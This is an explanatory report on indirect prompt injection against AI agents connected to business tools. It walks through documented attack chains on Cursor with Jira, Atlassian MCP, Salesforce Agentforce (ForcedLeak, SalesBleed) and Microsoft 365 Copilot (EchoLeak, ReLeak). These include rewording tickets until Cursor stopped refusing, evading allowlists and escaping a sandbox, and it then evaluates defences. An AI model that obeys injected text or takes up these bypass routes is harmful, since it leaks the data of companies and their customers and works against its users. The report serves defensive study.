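# Tracking Untrusted Data Through the Business Tools That Feed AI Agents

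## How outside text reaches an AI agent through business software

Business software copies text from one program to another, so an email from outside a company may exist a week later as a support ticket, an entry in an engineering queue and a line in an internal report. Many companies have connected AI agents to these programs. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. An agent that reads one of those copies may mistake a stranger's sentence for an instruction and carry it out with the access of the employee it works for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Many defences against it depend on knowing which text came from outside, but the designers of ordinary business software had little reason to preserve that information.

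### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs ordinary code around the model to carry out actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes how the two work together. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of every available tool and its parameters. The model returns either an answer in plain language or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. Both are sequences of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the application tells them apart by their structure. If the model requests a tool, the application runs it, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting a tool.

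The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next. In the simplest design, it passes on whatever call the model requests. The application, not the model, executes the call, so code can inspect the call first and refuse it. The weakness is that tool results go into the same conversation the model uses to choose its next step, so text returned by a tool can change what the agent does.

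The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common interface to tools and data, which spares developers most of the work of writing a separate connection for each business system. It has spread quickly, with close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, according to the note on its July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A small program called a server connects the agent's software to the wiki, the database or the mail system. Under the specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent's software requests the server's list of tools and receives a name, a description and a schema of expected arguments for each. To call a tool, it sends the tool's name and arguments, and gets back a result, often plain text. The model may pick and call tools on its own, although the specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a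 call.

The July version also removed sessions. Each request is now independent and must include the protocol version and the client software's identity and capabilities. A mail server asked to send a message therefore receives the recipient and the text, but the required fields do not include what the agent read beforehand.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the system's main user types instructions meant to override the developer's. Indirect prompt injection is carried out by someone else, who alters a document, web page or other resource that the system will later pull into the model's context. The user asks for something harmless, and the system retrieves the attacker's text along with the material it needs for the task.

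Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They argued that when a model retrieves outside documents, processing them comes close to running code that somebody else wrote. They listed email as a delivery route, since anyone can send a message to an inbox that an assistant reads. They also pointed out that a model in one application might write an injected instruction into a memory that other applications share, an early description of text that moves between systems before it does damage.

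A model can follow instructions in a tool result because no separate mechanism enforces the roles assigned to messages. Each message is tagged as system, user, assistant or tool, and developers intend the model to treat tool messages as information, not instructions. But before every query, the application turns the whole conversation into one string, so the role tags are just part of the text the model reads.

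Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database runs it. They use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model predicts the next token from all the text before it and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiting system will score. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a privileged program acts for someone who lacks its privileges, and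 doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal states to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. How the text sounded affected the role more than its tag did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers registered the least role confusion and 70% where they registered the most. In another test in the same paper, standard injections failed at least 98% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance largely to models having learned familiar attack patterns in training, which would fit the success of human testers who adapt their attacks. Whether or not that explanation is right, a developer cannot promise that a given model will ignore a given sentence.

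### A running example

Tilbrook is a fictional company that makes coffee machines for offices. An outsider emails its support address about a leaking valve. In a separate paragraph of the email, the sender asks any AI agent reading it to send customer records to an outside address.

Tilbrook's helpdesk software turns the email into a ticket. Because the ticket concerns a fault, a connector copies it into the issue tracker, where the engineers follow defects. Every Friday a scheduled job has a language model summarise the open issues on an internal wiki page titled "Known faults", and the summary quotes the customers' descriptions at some length. On Monday an account manager asks the company's agent to read that page, look up which customers own the affected machines and email them the workaround. The agent has tools to read the wiki, query the customer database and send email.

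A hop is a transfer of text between systems before an agent reads it. The outsider's paragraph makes three hops, and information can be lost at each one and again when the agent reads the text. The details below are invented but not unusual, though real products differ in what they keep.

| Step | What the receiving system records about the author | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Email to helpdesk ticket | The sender's address and display name, with "email" as the channel | The mail server's check on whether the sending domain was genuine |
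| Ticket to issue tracker | The connector's own service account as reporter, plus a link back to the ticket | The customer's name and address, and the channel |
| Issue tracker to wiki page | The scheduled job's account as editor, plus the issue numbers | The reporter of each issue, and the line between quoted and newly composed sentences |
| Wiki page to agent | Nothing about the author, though the server may add the time of the last change | The page's editor and its edit history |

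Each of these systems works as its makers intended. The helpdesk still has the outsider's address, but the issue tracker shows an internal account as the author. By Friday the paragraph is on a staff-only page, among sentences about other faults. A patient employee could trace it back through the issue number and the link to the ticket, but code that inspects only the page could not.

The last row follows from the protocol. A text item in an MCP result can carry optional notes on its intended audience, priority and modification time, but none of these fields records who wrote the text. A server may also return structured data in any shape its developer likes, so Tilbrook's wiki server could add the page's editor. The editor would be correctly listed as the scheduled job's account, but that doesn't identify who wrote the text.

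MCP has hints that describe a whole tool, and one of them marks whether the tool deals with outside parties. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) advised developers to turn that hint off for closed-domain tools, and noted that "external" might mean anything beyond the corporate network. A Tilbrook developer could follow this advice, mark the wiki tool as closed, and so label a stranger's paragraph as internal. Proposed hints about trust and sensitivity were still drafts at that time.

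### Sources, sinks and labels

Web programmers dealt with untrusted input long before language models. A script behind a web form receives text from anybody and may put it into a system command or a file name. The programming language Perl has a safeguard for this called taint mode, which Perl's security documentation strongly suggests for server programs and for any program that runs on someone else's behalf. The interpreter marks input from outside the program as tainted and stops the script from using anything derived from it to affect anything else outside the program. *Perl*, a guide for programmers, adds the qualification "by accident", since a programmer who has checked a value can still use it on purpose.

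Most of the vocabulary for agents comes from this tradition. A source is where data enters, such as the form field or Tilbrook's support inbox. A sink is an action or output through which data can do harm or leave, such as the system command or the agent's email tool. A label is a machine-readable mark on data that records how much to trust it or who may read it. Taint tracking means marking untrusted data and copying the mark to everything derived from it. Information-flow control is the wider method of enforcing, in code, rules about which labelled data may influence or reach which sinks.

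Labels describe two properties of data, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is how far the data may be trusted. Costa and colleagues label it trusted or untrusted in the simplest case, and in a richer version they use the set of people who could have written the data. Confidentiality is who may read the data, and its label can be public or secret, or a list of permitted readers. In their example, a search of a corporate database returns confidential and trusted information, while a web search returns public and untrusted information. Tilbrook's wiki page is confidential but only partly trustworthy, since only staff may read it and a stranger wrote part of it. The customer records are confidential, and trustworthy except for the fields that customers fill in themselves.

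In these terms, the attack on Tilbrook uses low-integrity text to steer a tool call that sends confidential data to a sink with an outside reader. A rule could stop the attack by blocking any email that untrusted text has influenced, or by blocking the sending of customer records to an address that isn't authorized to receive them.

Taint tracking is harder in an agent than in a Perl script. The Perl interpreter executes every operation, so it can carry the mark from one variable to the next. A language model processes all its input together, and code outside it cannot determine which sentence led to which word, so the cautious approach is to give its output the labels of all that input. In Costa and colleagues' design, tools supply the initial labels as they fetch data. To do this, Tilbrook's wiki tool would need on Monday the information about the text's origin that the helpdesk had the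 week before.

### The three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a test that needs no labels. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The third includes loading an image from a web address or giving the user a link to click, since either request can carry stolen data. Willison (2025) soon recognised the same combination in an Atlassian server that read support tickets from the public.

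Tilbrook's agent meets all three conditions. It can query customer records, it reads a wiki page that contains a stranger's text, and it can send email. An administrator who went down the list of tools would probably count only two, because an internal wiki doesn't look like a source of untrusted content. Applying the test correctly requires knowing where the text on each page came from.

No single tool on the list creates the risk. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) post on tool hints, a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, and the risk comes from an agent using several tools together in a session. MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft, but an agent with no way to send data out can still delete records or give its user a false summary. The account manager's request at Tilbrook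 needs all three capabilities, so the agent couldn't complete it if one were removed.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence about defences comes from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces, called suites. Workspace has email, a calendar and cloud files; Slack has team messages and web pages; Banking has payments and statements; and Travel has bookings. The suites contain 97 user tasks in total, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments. Each suite also has injected goals, such as sending money to the attacker, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every injected goal in the same suite. Workspace, for instance, began with 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 pairs.

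The first version had 629 pairs. The current version, which *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses for its tests, has 949 pairs for the same 97 user tasks, so all the added pairs come from new attacker goals. Results published in different years may be based on different totals.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report it both without attacks and under attack, where each pair of a legitimate task and an attacker's goal counts separately. Attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Fixed code checks both by inspecting the state of the simulated workplace afterwards, for example whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

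Xu and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, as agents with no added defence. On average, the models completed 59.4% of tasks without an attack and 50.2% under attack, and the attacks succeeded in 16.7% of cases. The attack success rate excludes 20 pairs in which the goal is only a sentence in the final answer. Security scores need to be read alongside task completion, because an agent that does almost nothing will rarely carry out an attacker's instructions either. Xu and colleagues therefore discount a perfect security score if the agent completes fewer than a tenth of its tasks. In their tests, stronger models followed injections more often, as Debenedetti and colleagues had found two years earlier.

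Some AgentDojo cases share Tilbrook's difficulty, in that the job itself requires the tools the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues put these at 17% of the original pairs. However, the attack text sits directly in the data that a tool returns, without Tilbrook's hops through several business systems. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attack text is placed where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. A defence can therefore score well by treating the inbox as untrusted, without working out who wrote a paragraph on an internal page.

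## The documented attack chains

Outside a test environment such as AgentDojo, an attacker first has to get text into the data an agent reads. Since June 2025 several security companies have published attacks that start with something any stranger can do, such as filing a support ticket, filling in a web form or sending an email. The text then sits in a business system until an employee gives an agent a routine task that involves reading it.

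Most of these chains are shorter than Tilbrook's. All but one of the chains below have a single hop, if we count the outsider's text entering the company's own system as the first hop, as we did when Tilbrook's helpdesk turned an email into a ticket. The other chain has two hops, and the researchers tested only what happens after the second.

### Support tickets

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers can connect it through MCP to Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, and ask it to look into the tickets assigned to them, summarise open issues or close a ticket. *AgentFlayer*, published by the AI security company Zenity Labs in August 2025, reports that many companies automatically copy tickets into Jira from customer-service software such as Zendesk, and that an outsider can create a Zendesk ticket by emailing the support address. The outsider's text therefore passes from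 email to Zendesk and then to Jira before Cursor reads it. Tilbrook's connector makes the same kind of copy.

Zenity's researcher tested two attacks. In the first, a developer asks Cursor for help with a ticket containing instructions to search the code repository for secrets, the keys and tokens that programs use to log in to other services. Cursor refused the first version, noting in its displayed reasoning that it should not expose sensitive data. After the researcher reworded the ticket, Cursor extracted an access token from the repository.

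The second attack targeted files outside the repository, which some developers let Cursor read to help with troubleshooting. The researcher saved dummy cloud credentials on the test machine and turned on a Cursor setting for protecting external files, but it did not stop the agent from reading them. Cursor rejected several versions of the ticket before one succeeded. Cursor then searched the local folders, found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them. It did not send the request because the researcher had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor calls tools without asking for approval. Zenity says that Cursor would have sent the credentials automatically with auto-run on, and that the mode is commonly used because approving every call is exhausting.

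The refusals limit what these tests prove, because the researcher could read the stated reason for each one and adjust the ticket, while a stranger who emails a support address would not see them. The tests also started from a ticket already in Jira. Zenity described the copying from Zendesk but did not run it, so the post gives no evidence of how much of the email would arrive intact, or whether the Jira ticket would still show that an outsider wrote it.

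Zenity named two ways the agent could leak a secret. It could put the secret in the URL of a web request to a server the attacker controls, or write it in a comment on the Jira ticket. The comment is especially useful to an attacker when Jira and Zendesk sync in both directions, because the sync can then copy it back to Zendesk, where the outsider's conversation with the company began.

Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied three days later that it was a known issue and warned that MCP servers connected to untrusted data sources pose a serious risk. It advised users to review each server before installing it, to use only servers that access trusted content, and to set up an ignore file, which lists files to keep away from the agent. Cursor did not announce any change to the product in its reply.

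A developer would struggle to apply that advice to Jira, which looks as trustworthy as Tilbrook's wiki. Someone else, perhaps in the support department, may have switched on the synchronisation years earlier. Zenity addresses this problem more directly. It recommends listing the data sources connected to each server and checking whether any of them can receive text from outside the company. But this one-time inventory goes out of date as soon as someone adds a connector.

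The other ticket case needs no copying between products. Jira Service Management is Atlassian's helpdesk software, where a company's customers can file requests through a portal. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates an attack through this portal for the network security company Cato Networks. An outsider files a ticket that contains instructions. A support engineer then handles the ticket with an AI model, Claude Sonnet in the demonstration, connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data, and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

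The sink is a reply on a support ticket, which is what a helpdesk agent is supposed to produce, and no data goes to an unfamiliar web address. The outsider never has access to the MCP server, and the engineer does nothing unusual.

Waizel and colleagues also described a longer chain that they did not demonstrate. In it, an attacker takes over the email account of a business partner and files a request for a product improvement. When a product manager answers it with an AI template, instructions hidden in the request make the agent add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to what looks like an internal page. The agent thus turns an outsider's text into comments that appear to come from inside the company. The next day, a tester reading the issue tracker clicks the link, and malware reaches the tester's machine.

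Waizel and colleagues published their demonstration on 19 June 2025. They give no date for reporting it to Atlassian and mention no reply or fix. They argue that any company that connects an AI model to a system open to outsiders has the same exposure, whichever vendor it uses. They recommend a rule, available in a Cato product, that blocks or flags any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something.

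### Web forms and customer records

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to store their customers' details and the state of every deal. Its standard Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and saves each submission as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. An ordinary use of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, is to have an agent go through new leads. Anyone on the internet can therefore write text that an agent with access to the customer database will read after one hop.

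Noma Labs, the research arm of a security company, published an attack along this path, called ForcedLeak, in September 2025. To check whether the agent would keep to sales matters, the researchers first submitted a simple question unrelated to sales, and the agent answered it (Dataconomy, 2025). They then put instructions in the form's description field, which has room for tens of thousands of characters. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) identifies this field as the entry point. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent then followed them and gathered data from the CRM.

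The attack sent the data out in an image's URL, a route that Willison's test for data theft already covers. Several later attacks use the same method because it requires no click and no tool for sending messages.

Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load material, should have blocked a request to an attacker's server. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's team registered it again for about $5, according to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*. Because the domain was still on the list, the policy allowed the request to reach the researchers.

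Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. By 8 September, Salesforce had regained control of the expired domain and begun enforcing a list called Trusted URLs for Agentforce and for Einstein, its other family of AI features. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, agents can no longer send output to untrusted web addresses. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and attributes it partly to the agent obeying injected instructions, which the list does not prevent. The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to keep such instructions out by checking form input for possible injections and sanitising data from untrusted sources, but this left the work to Salesforce's customers.

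Public forms were the entry point again in April 2026. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, records that Capsule Security had found ways to use such forms to extract corporate data from Agentforce and from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Both vendors issued patches.

Zenity Labs published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak. The attack starts the same way. A stranger submits a Web-to-Lead form, the text becomes a lead, and an employee asks Agentforce to process it. The attacker never logs in to Salesforce. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that, in the researchers' setup, the agent that handled the lead could also read the company's accounts. Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses, and noted that an attacker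 could have requested any other data the agent's query tool could reach. The lead also stays in the database, so the instructions may work on any later request that involves it.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that SalesBleed evaded Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce had used to stop ForcedLeak. Trusted URLs should have removed the outgoing address from the agent's answer, but a flaw in how it checked addresses let the address through. As in ForcedLeak, the agent returned an image whose address contained CRM data, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. SalesBleed bypassed the list of trusted addresses, whereas ForcedLeak had used an address that was wrongly on it. Zenity reported the evasion less than nine months after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, and throughout that time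 a stranger could still put instructions into a lead and have an agent follow them.

According to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), Agentforce could also show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out.

Two further weaknesses involved Slack, the workplace messaging service, which companies can connect to Agentforce. Slack fetches the page behind a link as soon as the link appears in a message, to show a preview. If the link points to an attacker's server and has CRM data in its address, the attacker receives the data without anyone clicking. The other weakness let Agentforce post replies in Slack threads without the user's confirmation or a clear sign of who had initiated them. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages to a company's staff under the name of the company's agent. As in the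 scenario that Waizel and colleagues sketched, the outsider's text appears to come from inside the company, but this time researchers demonstrated it.

Accounts differ on when the fix was complete. Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce fully fixed the evasion of Trusted URLs on 18 August, and treats the issue as settled by that fix. According to Antipov, Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August and the correct attribution of Slack messages on 20 August, but confirmed that the whole chain was fixed only by 21 September, three days before publication. The later date makes sense if the Slack weaknesses count, since the last change was to require user confirmation by default before the risky Slack actions.

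Zenity regards the flaws as one instance of a general design. The elements it lists are close to Willison's three conditions, with the display of links or images as the means of external communication. A list of the agent's tools would not include this channel, because displaying an answer is not a tool.

### Emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which it searches the user's stored material for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The material includes email from outside the company. An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to open a message, because Copilot may retrieve it whenever the user asks about something related.

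Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, used this in an attack called EchoLeak, which it disclosed on 11 June 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes the sequence. The attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary business document and gets past the classifier that Microsoft uses to detect injected instructions. When the user later asks Copilot a business question, the retrieval system adds the email to the prompt. The model follows the hidden instructions, finds sensitive internal data and puts it into a link or an image address in its answer. The user's software fetches image addresses automatically.

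Microsoft also had a policy that stopped browsers from loading images from unknown servers. The researchers bypassed it through two of Microsoft's own services, SharePoint and Teams. As with the expired domain at Salesforce, the list of permitted destinations included one that an attacker could use.

Fortune (2025) called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim does not have to interact with the attacker's message. The term is a little generous, since the victim does have to ask Copilot a question. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Simon Willison described it as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products, in which a model places private data in the address of a link. Both descriptions can be right, because EchoLeak used a known method of stealing data but was new in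 needing no click. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft partially fixed it in April and fully fixed it in May with a change to its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim Labs for reporting the issue so that the company could address it "before our customers were impacted".

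Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team returned to Copilot the following year. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, presented three more chains that use an email to steal data. As in EchoLeak, the email sits unread in the inbox until the user asks Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves it. The victim never has to open anything, whereas SearchLeak, a Copilot attack from June 2026, requires the victim to click a crafted link (ThaiCERT, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, 2026).

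*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three attack chains that differ in how the data leaves. In the first, Copilot puts confidential data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing search service passes the data to the attacker's server when it fetches the image. In the second, Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and a background process at Microsoft later accesses the link. The third uses Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no network connection. The researchers got past the isolation, and their code sent the data directly to an outside server.

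In the first two chains, Microsoft's infrastructure sent the request that carried the data out. The user's computer did not contact the attacker, so a company monitoring its employees' network traffic would not have seen the request. The second chain also has a delay, because the data leaves when the background process handles the file rather than when Copilot answers.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing images on 15 November. It rated the code interpreter flaw critical, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. Microsoft again made all three fixes on its side. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the same dates and notes that the sandbox's block on outgoing traffic was a documented protection that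 customers might reasonably have relied on.

Faisal attributes the recurrence to Copilot's growth. The assistant had learned to display images, write files and run code, and each ability gave data another way to leave. Cato attributes it to Copilot's handling of input. Copilot could not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three attacks. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The two explanations are compatible, and the dates support both. In May 2025 Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used to extract data, and eighteen months later it was still closing other routes that started from the same inbox.

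### Evidence of criminal use

Every chain above is a researcher's demonstration. Cato knows of no exploitation of the ReLeak flaws, Microsoft said it fixed EchoLeak before the flaw affected customers, and 三村 found no confirmed abuse of SalesBleed in the published material. The security companies that found the flaws sell protection against them, so they have a reason to publicise any criminal cases they find.

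The OECD monitor's entry on Capsule Security's findings classifies them as an incident that caused harm, on the grounds that someone exploited the vulnerabilities in practice. But the entry is an AI-generated summary, and the exploitation it describes is the discovery by Capsule's researchers. It mentions no criminal and no company that lost data. Such databases can put a successful demonstration in the same category as a theft, so an accurate count of incidents requires checking what each entry describes.

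In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Such tools make future attacks more likely, but their existence is not evidence that an attack has occurred or that the tools would work against the chains above.

The lack of known thefts is also weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for ordinary break-ins, because companies whose agents leaked data this way might not know. These attacks involve no stolen password or suspicious login. In the Atlassian demonstration, the model used the support engineer's permissions to comment on a ticket, so the company's logs would probably show an engineer answering a customer. An investigator would need a reason to read the customer's original message and connect it with the reply.

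Criminals also had time to exploit these flaws. ForcedLeak stayed open for six weeks after Noma reported it. Salesforce took eleven weeks to fix the evasion of Trusted URLs and sixteen to complete the SalesBleed fixes, and Microsoft took at least twelve to fix the Bing image flaw in ReLeak. EchoLeak took about four months to fix. These periods are counted from the researchers' reports, and the flaws had existed for an unknown time before that. No fix ended the exposure for Cursor and Jira, and users were only advised to be careful about which servers they connected.

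The evidence that the flaws were real is much stronger. Salesforce and Microsoft changed their products in response, and Cursor's team acknowledged the problem. Only the Atlassian case relies on the researchers' word and a video of the demonstration. Longer chains, in which text passes through several systems before an agent reads it, remain poorly documented. Zenity's route from Zendesk to Jira is the only one in the table with more than one hop, and nobody sent the email in that work.

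### The cases side by side

| Case and publication | Entry and hops | Agent and what it could reach | Way out | Reported and fixed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian MCP, Cato Networks, June 2025 | Ticket in a customer portal; one hop | AI model connected to Atlassian's MCP server; internal data open to the support engineer | Reply written into the outsider's own ticket | No dates given | None recorded |
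| EchoLeak, Aim Labs, June 2025 | Email to an employee; one hop | Microsoft 365 Copilot; internal data open to the user | Link or image address in Copilot's answer | Reported January 2025; fixed May 2025 | Server-side fix |
| Cursor and Jira, Zenity Labs, August 2025 | Email to a support address, copied from Zendesk to Jira; two hops, neither tested | Cursor; secrets in the code repository and on the developer's machine | Web request, or comment on the ticket | Reported 27 June 2025; no fix announced | "Known issue"; advice to connect only trusted content |
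| ForcedLeak, Noma Labs, September 2025 | Salesforce web form; one hop | Agentforce; CRM records | Image request to an expired domain that was still on the permitted list | Reported 28 July 2025; fixed by 8 September 2025 | Recovered the domain and enforced Trusted URLs |
| SalesBleed, Zenity Labs, September 2026 | Salesforce web form; one hop | Agentforce; leads, accounts and connected Slack channels | Image request or Slack preview that evaded Trusted URLs; phishing posts in Slack | Reported 1 June 2026; Trusted URLs fixed 18 August, whole chain confirmed by 21 September 2026 | Repaired Trusted URLs; added attribution and confirmation in Slack |
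| ReLeak, Cato Networks, December 2026 | Email to an employee; one hop | Microsoft 365 Copilot; work emails, chats and files | Image fetched by Bing, link in a generated file, or code that escaped network isolation | Reported 29 July to 20 August 2026; fixed 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | Three server-side fixes |

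## The case for filters, approvals and closed exits

Nearly every fix in these cases blocked a route by which data could leave or added a check just before that point. Willison had seen the same pattern in more than a dozen earlier products, whose vendors usually blocked the route the stolen data took. No published account of the fixes mentions recording who wrote the text the agent read.

Vendors have good reasons to work this way. To track authorship, Tilbrook's helpdesk, issue tracker, wiki and agent, which may come from four different companies, would all have to record the same information and preserve it through every copy. A filter or a list of permitted addresses works alongside the agent and requires no changes to the other products. Both also work without a record of who wrote a text. A filter that inspects every tool result checks the "Known faults" page as closely as an email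 from a stranger, even though the page no longer shows who wrote it.

### Training the model to resist

A better model is the easiest protection for a customer to adopt. During training, developers can place injected instructions in tool results and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. Everyone who uses the model then benefits without changing anything else.

The results have improved quickly, though they differ between companies. OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained through self-play. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while instructions hidden in content the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time.

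Anthropic reported lower rates in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. One test used 1,130 attacks that red-teaming participants had devised. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The rate for the most resistant model from any other company was 16.5%. In a separate browser test, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5% with Opus 4.8 to 3.7% with Opus 5.

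A company's choice of model may therefore matter more than any defence it adds. But training only makes failures rarer, and the customer can't predict which sentence will cause one. In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Filters between the agent and its tools

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested simple filters by placing two "firewalls", each a language model with a fixed prompt, between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the Minimizer receives the user's request, the tool's description and the arguments the agent is about to send, and removes any data the tool doesn't need. After the call, the Sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool's result, and rewrites the result without the suspected injection, so the agent never sees the original.

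Neither firewall requires retraining or a separate policy for each task, and the researchers used the same Sanitizer prompt for every model and benchmark. They also assumed they wouldn't know which tools an attacker had reached, so the Sanitizer treats every tool result as suspect. The Sanitizer is itself a language model, so the attacker's text can fool it too. But because it has no tools, the most it can do when fooled is pass on bad text. It can't take actions such as sending an email.

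The table gives Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model that readily follows injected instructions. Repeating the request means restating the user's task as the agent works, and spotlighting means marking tool results as untrusted text. In CaMeL, a more elaborate design, the agent writes its plan as a program before reading any untrusted data. CaMeL's completion and attack figures come from its developers' paper because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them.

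| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Mean input tokens per task | Mean output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 3,764 | 303 |
| Repeating the request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% | 5,854 | 387 |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% | 3,914 | 295 |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% | Not given | Not given |
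| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% | Not given | Not given |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% | 2,036 | 1,675 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% | Not given | Not given |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% | 13,463 | 1,843 |

On its own, the Sanitizer stopped every attack. It reduced task completion by about nine percentage points when there was no attack, but raised it by nineteen during attacks, since an undefended agent often abandons the user's task for the attacker's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the Sanitizer in place and no attack under way. In two, the Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. In the other seven, the information was still there and the agent made a mistake. Adding the Minimizer made things worse because it removed details the tools needed.

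The Sanitizer also used far fewer input tokens than CaMeL, and fewer than the undefended agent, presumably because the agent carries shorter tool results through the rest of the conversation. A few very long runs inflate CaMeL's average, but its median was still 3,643 input tokens per task, compared with 1,030 for the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer's median output was higher, however, at 723 tokens compared with CaMeL's 585. The full set of attacks took about 3.5 times as long to run with the Sanitizer as with no defence. On the two suites where the researchers timed both defences, CaMeL took 2.5 times as long as the Sanitizer.

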